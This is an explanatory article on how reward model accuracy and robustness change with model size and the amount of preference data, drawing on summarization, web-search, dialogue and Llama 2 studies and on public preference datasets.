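# How reward model accuracy and robustness change with model size and preference data

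## What a reward model is and what it means to scale one

A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two responses to the same prompt a person would prefer. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use the score to train a second language model, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's outputs, on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in making chat assistants. Some researchers call them preference models, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably.

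The reward model stands in for human judges, who are slow and expensive, and its errors carry over to any policy that learns from it. An obvious way to try to reduce those errors is to scale up, with a larger reward model, more human judgments, or a stronger pretrained model to start from. Whether scaling helps depends partly on how one measures improvement.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked them to pick the better one. Their released dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons, most of them judged by only one labeler. In the dialogue experiments of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement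 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply and continued the conversation from it. The researchers discarded comparisons with only the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally.

Rankings produce comparisons faster. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and nine ranked responses contain 36 pairs. But those pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all pairs from one prompt together in training. A dataset can therefore hold less independent evidence than its number of comparisons suggests.

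Training starts from a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The model's last layer converts its internal representation into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers replace this layer with a scalar head, a set of weights that converts the representation at the last token into a single number. The head starts with random weights, and the rest of the network starts with its pretrained weights.

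The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, connects scores to preferences. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average over all comparisons of

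−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

A model that scores every response the same has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. (Logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) On a single comparison, scoring the preferred response 3 points higher than the other gives a loss of 0.05, and scoring it 3 points lower gives 3.05, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

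A model with a head of this kind is a scalar reward model. A generative reward model keeps its ordinary text output and gives its judgment either as a written critique or as the probabilities it assigns to particular tokens, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) adds a semi-scalar type, which produces both a critique and a number. It also separates pointwise models, which score each response individually, from pairwise models, which compare two. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model is scalar and pointwise, although it learns from pairs of responses.

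### Using the score

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one, with no change to the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning does change them. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Over many rounds the policy can drift a long way from where it began. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

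R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the policy during training, π₀ is the policy at the start of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The average of that log ratio, over responses drawn from π, is the KL divergence between the two policies. It is zero when the policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a policy produced only the top-scoring eighth of the original policy's responses, in their original proportions, each of those responses would be eight times as likely as before, and the KL divergence would be log 8, or 2.08 nats.

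For best-of-n there is a formula. Let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. A single random response has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u for the winning response is −1/n, and so

KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n−1)/n.

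This comes to 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so larger distances require a much larger n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reached about 6 nats with n = 1,000 and needed n = 60,000 to reach 10.

The formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample to exactness is a policy with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better response every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n becomes. At n = 8 the true value is 0.67 nats and the formula gives 1.20. The error is small when every response is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain a repeat, which is usually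 true of long free-form answers but often not of one-word answers.

### What can grow

Researchers can scale three things: the number of parameters in the reward model, the number of comparisons it learns from, and the pretraining compute behind the language model it started as. They can vary the number of comparisons freely by training on part of a dataset, but parameters and pretraining compute are harder to vary separately.

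Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text, so total compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Developers tend to train all models in a family on the same text. For example, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens in its first pretraining stage. For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, compute rises in proportion to N when D is fixed, so a model with ten times the parameters has also had ten times the pretraining compute.

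A small and a large reward model from the same family differ both in their capacity during preference training and in what they learned before it. Comparing them can show that a larger starting model helps, but not which of these differences is responsible. Comparing models of equal size with different pretraining would be a better test, but these mostly come from different families or generations, which also differ in the text they were trained on and in their later fine-tuning.

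### What researchers measure

Papers most often report held-out accuracy, which is the share of unseen comparisons, from the same source as the training data, on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. A gap of 0.01 between the two scores counts as much as a gap of 5. The Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparisons depends on the size of the gap, so a model can lower its loss by becoming less overconfident, without changing which response it scores higher in any pair. Results on one measure are therefore not interchangeable with results on the other.

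Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on prompts, responses or annotators unlike those in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a mild test, in which the researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out. Harder tests use new topics, responses from stronger models, or wrong answers in polished prose. Some reveal a style bias, such as higher scores for longer answers.

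Another measure is quality after optimization, meaning how good people, or a trusted substitute for them, find the responses after best-of-n or reinforcement learning. This is what developers ultimately want, and accuracy is only an indirect guide to it. Accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of responses, whereas best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, which is more likely to be one the reward model overrates. Enough of this pressure leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. A reward model may also rank high on one measure but not on another for more ordinary reasons. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same comparisons, both from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The generative one was much better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when its scores were used for reinforcement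 learning. *RRC* attributes this to a mismatch between how generative models learn and the numerical scores that reinforcement learning needs.

### Why accuracy stops short of 100%

People disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier choices, so some labels in any test set favor the response that most people would reject. Suppose that the better response in every test pair has a true score exactly 1 higher than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers choose it 73.1% of the time. A perfect reward model, which gives every response its true score, would rank every pair correctly but match only 73.1% of the labels, and no model can be expected to do better. Its Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.58 nats, only 0.11 lower than the 0.69 for pure guessing.

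A reward model with a measured accuracy of 72% on that test set must be ordering about 98% of the pairs correctly, so its measured accuracy can barely improve. If the true gap were 3 on every pair, the ceiling would be 95.3%, and a model with the same 72% accuracy would be ordering only about 74% of the pairs correctly.

Simulations can set the label noise directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true gap and β here is the annotation quality. Labels are random at β = 0 and almost always correct when β is large. Raising β from 1 to 2 lifts the accuracy ceiling for a gap of 1 from 73% to 88%, with the same responses and the same reward model. Gao and colleagues removed the noise by always labeling the response with the higher true score as preferred, so label noise does not limit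 accuracy in their synthetic data.

Nobody knows the true gaps for human labels, so the usual substitute is the rate at which labelers agree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, close to the reward model's accuracy of 72.4%. Agreement between two labelers can be lower than the best accuracy a model could reach, because noise affects both labelers' choices, while a model that always predicts the majority choice is marked wrong only when the label is noisy. In the example with a gap of 1, two labelers would agree only 61% of the time. If labelers are interchangeable and every pair is equally hard, 72.6% agreement implies a ceiling of about 84%. If instead labelers split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest, the ceiling is 72.6%. The InstructGPT reward model could therefore have been at its limit or more than eleven points below it.

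Combining labels from several people removes some of the noise. On comparisons with several labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for one labeler. Agreement in their project also ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labeler and on how similar the two summaries were. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach therefore differs between datasets, so 70% on one may be a better result than 80% on another.

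The accuracy ceiling also drops as policies improve, because two good responses tend to have similar scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accuracy fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly, though they note that such pairs are also rarer in training and may be harder to judge. Their helpfulness model was otherwise well calibrated, with accuracy close to 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) at each predicted score gap Δ. But good calibration on average can hide poor calibration on pairs where annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted similar gaps on pairs with low and high agreement, even after training on every annotator's individual label, so a large gap is weak evidence that people would agree.

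### Power laws and logarithmic laws

Researchers summarize the effect of scale by fitting a curve, and two shapes come up repeatedly. A power law with a floor, in the form given by *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L = L∞ + A·X^(−α),

where L is the loss, X is the number of parameters, the number of training examples or the compute, and L∞ is the floor that no amount of X can get below. For a reward model, label noise puts a lower limit on that floor. Each doubling of X multiplies the part above the floor by the same factor, 2^(−α). In ordinary language modeling, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor and found α of about 0.076 for parameters, so that doubling the model multiplied the loss by 0.95. The exponent for the amount of text was similar, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reads the two as diminishing returns, a few percent off the loss for each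 doubling.

Under a logarithmic law, accuracy = a + b·log₂ X, so each doubling of X instead adds a fixed amount, b. For example, a hypothetical reward model might reach 65% accuracy after training on 10,000 comparisons, on a test set with a ceiling of 75%.

| Comparisons | Logarithmic law: one point gained per doubling | Power law: gap to the ceiling shrinks by a tenth per doubling |
|---|---|---|
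| 10,000 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 20,000 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 40,000 | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 80,000 | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| 10.24 million | 75.0% | 71.5% |

Returns diminish in both columns. Under the logarithmic law, the first extra point takes 10,000 new comparisons, the third takes 40,000 and the tenth takes more than five million. Returns diminish faster under the power law, because each doubling of the data gains less than the one before.

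After three doublings the two laws differ by 0.3 points. A test set of 2,000 comparisons has a standard error of about one point, so an experiment over an eightfold range of data is unlikely to distinguish them, and a good fit to either is not much evidence against the other. The gap becomes much larger with more data. One more doubling beyond the last row would put the logarithmic law at 76%, above what a perfect model could score, so a logarithmic trend in accuracy must eventually flatten, at a point that can't be predicted from the fitted line.

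## Accuracy gained per doubling in summarization, web search and dialogue

Many rules of thumb about scaling reward models come from three studies that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022. In each, researchers trained reward models of several sizes on human comparisons and estimated how much held-out accuracy rises when the data or the parameters double. Both kinds of scaling improved accuracy in all three studies, but doubling the parameters did more in the summarization study, while doubling the data did more in the web search and dialogue studies.

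### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single person.

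The figure of 1.8 points is an average of results that varied a good deal, and it combines the effects of extra capacity and extra pretraining compute. Accuracy depended on the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the scalar head, so the researchers trained each reward model from 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best. Their tables of agreement rates allow a rough check on the gain per doubling. On pairs of summaries from a 1.3B policy, the 1.3B reward model agreed with labelers 65.8% of the time and the 6.7B one 70.8%, a gain of 2.1 points per doubling. On pairs from a 6.7B policy, the rates were 67.5% and 69.7%, a gain of 0.9 points per doubling. Each rate has a standard error of one to two points, so the two gains are compatible with each other and with 1.8.

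The number of comparisons seems to have mattered more than their quality in this dataset. Comparisons that labelers were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but removing the unsure ones lowered the reward model's accuracy. Removing comparisons from the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve accuracy either.

### Answers based on web search

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers compared two answers to the same question, checking whether the references supported each claim, and took about ten minutes per comparison. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on 16,000 of them and kept 5,500 for evaluation.

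WebGPT's reward models had 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the parameters raised it by roughly 0.4, although Nakano and colleagues describe the parameter trends as noisier. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, almost the same rate as in the summarization study. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement whenever one labeler called a pair equal and the other did not.

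### Helpfulness in dialogue

The widest range of sizes is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's 2022 study. Its seven reward models ran from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. The researchers wanted to know whether to spend money on a larger dataset or on larger models, and they fitted a formula to the results on their helpfulness comparisons, of which they had about 96,000:

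accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000).

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The constant, 0.72, is the predicted accuracy of a reward model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. The largest reward model in the paper was about half that size.

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm in the formula, but elsewhere it gives log 64 as about 4.2 and (log 10)/400 as about 1/174, which are correct only for natural logarithms. If the formula also uses natural logarithms, doubling the parameters adds 0.007 × log 2 = 0.0049, or about 0.5 points, and doubling the comparisons adds 0.015 × log 2 = 0.0104, or about 1.0 point. With base-10 logarithms, both gains would be less than half as large.

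The formula implies that accuracy rises slowly with model size. At 80,000 comparisons, it predicts 65.7% accuracy for the 13-million-parameter model and 71.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model, a gain of about six points for a model 4,000 times as large.

The Anthropic researchers did not run separate training runs for each dataset size, D in this formula. They trained each model on the data once, at a fixed learning rate, and used its accuracy along the way to estimate what a smaller dataset would give. They also chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement on labels. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 test comparisons. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy on it was several percent lower than on the full test set.

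### How much data replaces a doubling of the parameters

All three results fit the same form,

accuracy = a + b·log₂ P + c·log₂ D,

where b is the gain from doubling the parameters and c the gain from doubling the comparisons. Multiplying the number of comparisons by k adds c·log₂ k to the accuracy. This equals the gain from doubling the parameters when

k = 2^(b/c).

For summarization, k is 2^(1.8/1.1), or 3.1. For WebGPT it is 2^(0.4/1.8), or 1.2, and for Anthropic's dialogue data it is 2^(0.007/0.015), or 1.4. The base of the logarithm in Anthropic's formula doesn't affect k, because changing the base scales both coefficients by the same factor.

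| | Summarization | Web search | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model sizes | 160M to 13B | 760M to 175B | 13M to 52B |
| Comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | up to about 16,000 | up to about 96,000 |
| Agreement between people | 72% | 73% | about 63% (researchers with crowdworkers) |
| Gain per doubling of comparisons | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |
| Gain per doubling of parameters | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
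| Increase in data worth a doubling of parameters | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Increase in parameters worth a doubling of data | 1.5 times | 23 times | 4.4 times |

These rates imply very different trade-offs between collecting more comparisons and training a larger model. On the WebGPT figures, about 2,700 more comparisons, or roughly 440 hours of labeling at ten minutes each, would improve a 175B reward model as much as doubling its size. On the summarization figures, matching a doubling of the model would take about 135,000 comparisons on top of the original 64,000. Anthropic's formula is closer to the WebGPT figures, since a 13B reward model with about 153,000 comparisons should match a 52B model with 80,000.

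Two of these examples extrapolate well beyond the data. All three sets of gains in the table come from 100,000 comparisons or fewer, whereas Meta's Llama 2 project later used more than a million. The formula also assumes that doubling the data raises accuracy by the same amount for small and large models.

### Why the exchange rates differ

Rounding in the published figures cannot explain the disagreement. The summarization rate could be between 2.9 and 3.4 before rounding, and the other two would change by less than 0.1.

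Noise in the parameter trends is a more plausible explanation for WebGPT's low exchange rate, since WebGPT had only three model sizes. If the true gain per doubling were 0.8 points instead of 0.4, its exchange rate would be 1.4, the same as Anthropic's. But noise is unlikely to explain the gap with the summarization result. An exchange rate of 3.1 would require a parameter gain of about 2.9 points per doubling, which would put the 175B model 23 points ahead of the 760M model. The reported trend puts it about three points ahead, and a test set of 5,500 comparisons has a standard error of only about 0.6 points. Nakano and colleagues also put less effort into tuning the two smaller models, which should have lowered their accuracy and made the benefit of size look larger than it was.

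The range of model sizes does not explain the difference either. Diminishing returns to size could explain why WebGPT, which used the largest models, has the smallest gain. But Anthropic's gain per doubling is less than a third of the summarization gain, even though its range includes the whole summarization range and extends down to models with 13 million parameters, where gains should be large.

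Label noise makes every improvement look smaller. Suppose that each test label is correct with probability q and that a reward model orders a share s of the pairs correctly. Its measured accuracy is then

s·q + (1 − s)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)·s,

so only the fraction 2q − 1 of any real improvement shows up. If all labelers are equally reliable and all pairs equally hard, 72% agreement implies a fraction of 0.66, and 63% agreement implies 0.51. Correcting for this would raise the parameter gain from 1.8 to 2.7 points in summarization and from 0.5 to about 1.0 in dialogue, which leaves a wide gap. The correction also raises the data gain in the same proportion, so the exchange rate stays where it was.

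Noise in the training labels could work differently, by making each comparison less informative. But if a noisy comparison is as informative as some fixed fraction of a clean one, noise multiplies D by a constant. Under a logarithmic law, this lowers the whole curve without changing the gain per doubling. The simplest evidence against label noise as the explanation is that labelers agreed with each other at nearly the same rate in the summarization and WebGPT studies, whose exchange rates differ the most.

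Nearness to the accuracy ceiling doesn't explain why parameters helped more in some studies than in others, either. On pairs from the 1.3B policy, the 6.7B summarization reward model agreed with an individual labeler 70.8% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time, and a labeler agreed with the combined vote of several others 74.4% of the time. If 74.4% is roughly the ceiling, the model was within four points of it, yet parameters helped most in this study. For Anthropic's data, 63% agreement implies a ceiling of about 75.5% on the same simple assumptions, and the formula's 72% is also within four points of that.

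Perhaps doubling the scarcer resource, whether data or parameters, gives the larger gain. WebGPT had very large models and few comparisons, so extra data should have helped more. The summarization study had smaller models and more comparisons, so extra parameters should have helped more. But Anthropic had the smallest models and the most comparisons, so its gain from doubling parameters, relative to its gain from doubling data, should be the highest of the three.

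### The same models on different data

Anthropic trained models of the same sizes as in its dialogue experiments on the summarization comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, but the smooth trend from dialogue disappeared. The learning curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and the researchers could not find a simple formula for them.

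This result suggests that the data is a main cause of the disagreement. It may also explain why the summarization study found such a large gain from added parameters, since the sharp change falls inside that study's range of sizes. For example, if each doubling normally added 0.5 points but accuracy jumped by an additional 8 points somewhere between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, the average over the whole range would be about 1.8 points per doubling, even though that average would not be typical of any single doubling. This explanation is a conjecture, because Stiennon and colleagues report an average and do not describe a jump.

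The Anthropic researchers suggested that the change might be related to the source of the summaries, which they assumed was a 6B-parameter model. The published breakdown of the training data offers little support for this. Only about 7% of the comparisons include a summary written by a 6.7B model, and most of the others involve human reference summaries or summaries written by 750M or 1.3B models.

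Another possibility is that smaller models lack the reading skills needed to check a summary against a whole post. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, the 1.3B reward model preferred three random sentences from a post in their original order to a shuffled version 61% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so 76% of the time. When "What should I do?" was added to reference summaries of posts that didn't ask for advice, the 1.3B model preferred the unaltered summary only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7B model. But the larger model did worse on another test, preferring a post's title to the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the 1.3B model.

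The training recipes also differed. The summarization reward models started from a model fine-tuned to write summaries, and WebGPT's started from one fine-tuned on human browsing. Anthropic added a stage called preference model pretraining, which first trained the model on millions of pairs it built from public sources such as Stack Exchange votes, Reddit comments and reverted Wikipedia edits. The D in Anthropic's formula does not include these pairs.

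*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested this extra stage at different model sizes. With 500 pairs for the final training, the stage clearly helped models above about one billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less. This pattern should make size look more valuable and extra comparisons less valuable, at least for small datasets. That would raise Anthropic's exchange rate toward the summarization figure, so the extra stage cannot explain why Anthropic's rate is so much lower.

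A developer deciding whether to collect more preference labels or train a larger reward model can't safely rely on how the gains from doubling each compared on another task. A few training runs on part of the developer's own data would be a better guide, provided they cover enough model sizes to reveal a sudden jump in accuracy.

### Ranked preferences compared with imitation

Instead of training a reward model on a set of comparisons, a developer can discard the rejected responses and train a language model to imitate the preferred ones. The developer then ranks new responses by the average log probability the model assigns to their tokens. Askell and colleagues compared this method with preference modeling, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each already trained on 400 billion tokens of text.

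On three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, preference modeling was much more accurate than imitation and generally improved faster with model size: ranking summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and judging which of two situations is more pleasant. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as judging whether a piece of code passes its tests, the two methods performed and scaled about equally.

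A likely reason is that imitation handles degrees of quality badly. Training on only the best responses leaves little data, and training on more of them teaches the model to copy mediocre work. Preference modeling can learn from comparing two mediocre responses without learning to copy either. On the code task, imitation also had an advantage because the models had already seen a lot of Python code. Each category contained only a handful of datasets, and the researchers recommended further work before relying on the distinction.

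### Conflicting standards and better responses

Accuracy on one kind of data can understate what a larger reward model gains. Anthropic collected its harmlessness comparisons separately from its helpfulness comparisons, by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful replies. The two standards conflict, because a reply that assists with a dangerous request may be both helpful and harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports results for reward models trained on mixtures ranging from entirely helpfulness data to entirely harmlessness data in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one kind scored far below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, on the other, because the preference they had learned was systematically wrong there.

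Larger models were much less sensitive to the mixture. Their average accuracy over the two test sets stayed nearly flat across a broad range of proportions, while the smaller models' accuracy had a distinct peak. The researchers saw the same pattern when they kept the data fixed and gave the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the 13M model and by 1.5% for the 52B model. The researchers suggest that a large reward model may in effect classify the request first and then apply the appropriate standard.

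This is useful in practice because developers rarely know the right mixture in advance. The gain of 0.5 points per doubling doesn't include this advantage, because the formula describes models trained and tested on helpfulness alone. Larger reward models were also more robust in a separate experiment. The researchers split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one reward model while scoring them with the other.

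The formula also describes a fixed population of responses, and accuracy falls when both responses in a pair score highly. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar drop in summarization after the policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Their 1.3B and 6.7B reward models agreed with labelers on 67.5% and 69.7% of summary pairs from the 6.7B policy before that training, and on 57.4% and 62.3% of pairs from a 6.7B policy after it. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, although the second figure has a standard error of almost six points.

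These drops of seven to ten points are larger than the gain Anthropic's formula predicts from its smallest model to its largest. A reward model can therefore become less accurate on the responses that matter while its size and number of comparisons stay the same. The Anthropic researchers gave this as a reason to keep collecting comparisons of responses from the newest policies. These comparisons may improve accuracy more than the formula predicts, because it counts every comparison equally, regardless of which policy produced the responses.

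## Training on hundreds of thousands to millions of comparisons

In Anthropic's dialogue data, each doubling of the number of comparisons added one point of held-out accuracy. At that rate, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would add another 3.3 points. Later projects collected that many, and how much the extra comparisons helped depended on what they contained and which test was used.

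### Llama 2 and its weekly batches

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, describes a much larger collection effort. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and chose one. They also said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons this way, some about helpfulness and some about safety. It added about 1.5 million from public datasets, mostly Stack Exchange, for a total of 2,919,326.

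The researchers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model might struggle with both. They trained the helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount sampled from the remaining data. They made only one pass over the data because longer training had led to overfitting.

To study scaling, they trained reward models of several sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, on all the data collected up to each week. Larger models were more accurate when trained on similar amounts of data. Accuracy had "not yet plateaued" with the full dataset, which they take as a sign that more annotation would help.

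These curves do not isolate the effect of quantity. Annotators compared responses from the latest versions of the chat model, and the researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. If the curves use the pooled test set, as the paper's other results do, a reward model trained only on the early weeks was tested partly on responses from later versions of the chat model, which were missing from its training data. Each new batch therefore made the training data both larger and more relevant to the test set. Training on random subsets of the whole collection would have separated the two effects.

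The final helpfulness model reached only 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test, compared with 72.0% on Anthropic's. Close pairs explain much of the low figure. Accuracy was 80.7% where annotators had called one response significantly better and 54.7% where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Because the highest achievable accuracy on close pairs is low, average accuracy could level off while accuracy on clear pairs is still improving.

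### Four public datasets

A fixed dataset allows a cleaner test, because researchers can train on part of it and leave everything else unchanged. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons:

- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons;
- UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote the responses and also judged them;
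- LMSYS Arena, made up of votes from visitors to a website that compares chatbots;
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety.

The reward models started from OPT with 350 million parameters, TinyLlama with 1 billion, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion. The average gain was highest on SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the training data added 2.4 to 4.7 points of held-out accuracy, depending on the model. On all four datasets, the 7B models gained less from a doubling than the smaller models did.

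Shen and colleagues do not test why larger models gain less from more data. One possible reason is that larger models start closer to the accuracy ceiling. If each doubling of the data closes a tenth of the gap to a 75% ceiling, one doubling adds 1.5 points for a small model at 60% and 0.5 points for a large model at 70%. Another possibility is that a larger model already represents most of what makes a response good, and needs only enough comparisons to learn which of those qualities people prefer. Earlier exposure to the data is a less likely explanation. Llama 2's chat version had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF, but the pattern also appeared on datasets released after the model.

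The comparison does not isolate size, because the smaller models come from different families with different pretraining. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption in Anthropic's formula that doubling the data helps every model equally. If the pattern holds generally, larger reward models would gain less from additional labels.

The same paper measures how much of each dataset a reward model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Depending on the model, this took only 10% to 25% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, but at least half of those in SafeRLHF. A steady logarithmic trend would give much the same result for HH-RLHF, so the result does not show that most of that dataset is redundant. If final accuracy is 70%, 95% of it is 66.5%, which is 3.5 points lower. If accuracy rises one point with each doubling of the data, a model reaches that level 3.5 doublings before the end, with 9% of the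 data.

Shen and colleagues also flipped a share of the training labels at random. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and they call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". That description is generous because random guessing is 50% accurate. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 63% accuracy keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses 7 of its 20 percentage points above chance.

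Random flips do relatively little harm because they seldom reverse the majority. If 90% of people prefer a response, flipping 30% of the labels leaves it ahead with 66%. The model can still learn the right order, though with smaller score gaps. In the experiment, the predicted probabilities did move toward 50%. But on a close pair, the noise shrinks the majority's lead to 40% of its original size, so detecting it takes about 6.25 (1/0.4²) times as many comparisons.

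### Why held-out accuracy can rise while transfer stalls

RewardBench is a public benchmark that tests reward models on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Adding comparisons from the four datasets did not reliably raise RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety.

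More data can raise a reward model's held-out accuracy while making it less robust, as a constructed example shows. Suppose that in 10% of a dataset's pairs, the responses are equally good except that one ends with an offer of further help. Labelers choose the response with the offer 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons has not learned this preference and gets half of these pairs right. After 80,000 comparisons, it always prefers the offer and gets 70% of them right, which raises held-out accuracy by 0.10 × 20, or 2 points.

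Suppose we test both models on a benchmark of science questions. If no response contains an offer of help, what the second model learned about such offers doesn't change its score. But suppose 10% of the benchmark pairs are too hard for either model, and the wrong answer in each of those pairs ends with an offer. The first model guesses and gets half of them right, while the second gets them all wrong and so scores 5 points lower than the first.

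More comparisons from the same source would only strengthen the reward model's tendency to favor friendlier answers. A modest number of science comparisons could correct it, because they would include cases where the friendlier answer is wrong. The Llama 2 finding is compatible with this, since Meta kept adding comparisons of the responses its reward models would have to score.

### Weighting noisy and mixed data

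If relevance matters this much, a developer might do better by reweighting the existing comparisons. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small, carefully labeled target set to help choose a weight for each comparison in the Bradley-Terry loss.

The method starts by giving all comparisons equal weight and training the reward model. For each comparison, it then calculates how the model's loss on the target set would change if that comparison had counted slightly more. It raises the weights of comparisons that would lower this loss, reduces the others and continues training, over several complete runs. Neither the comparisons nor the reward model's architecture changes, but the method needs extra computation and the additional information in the target set.

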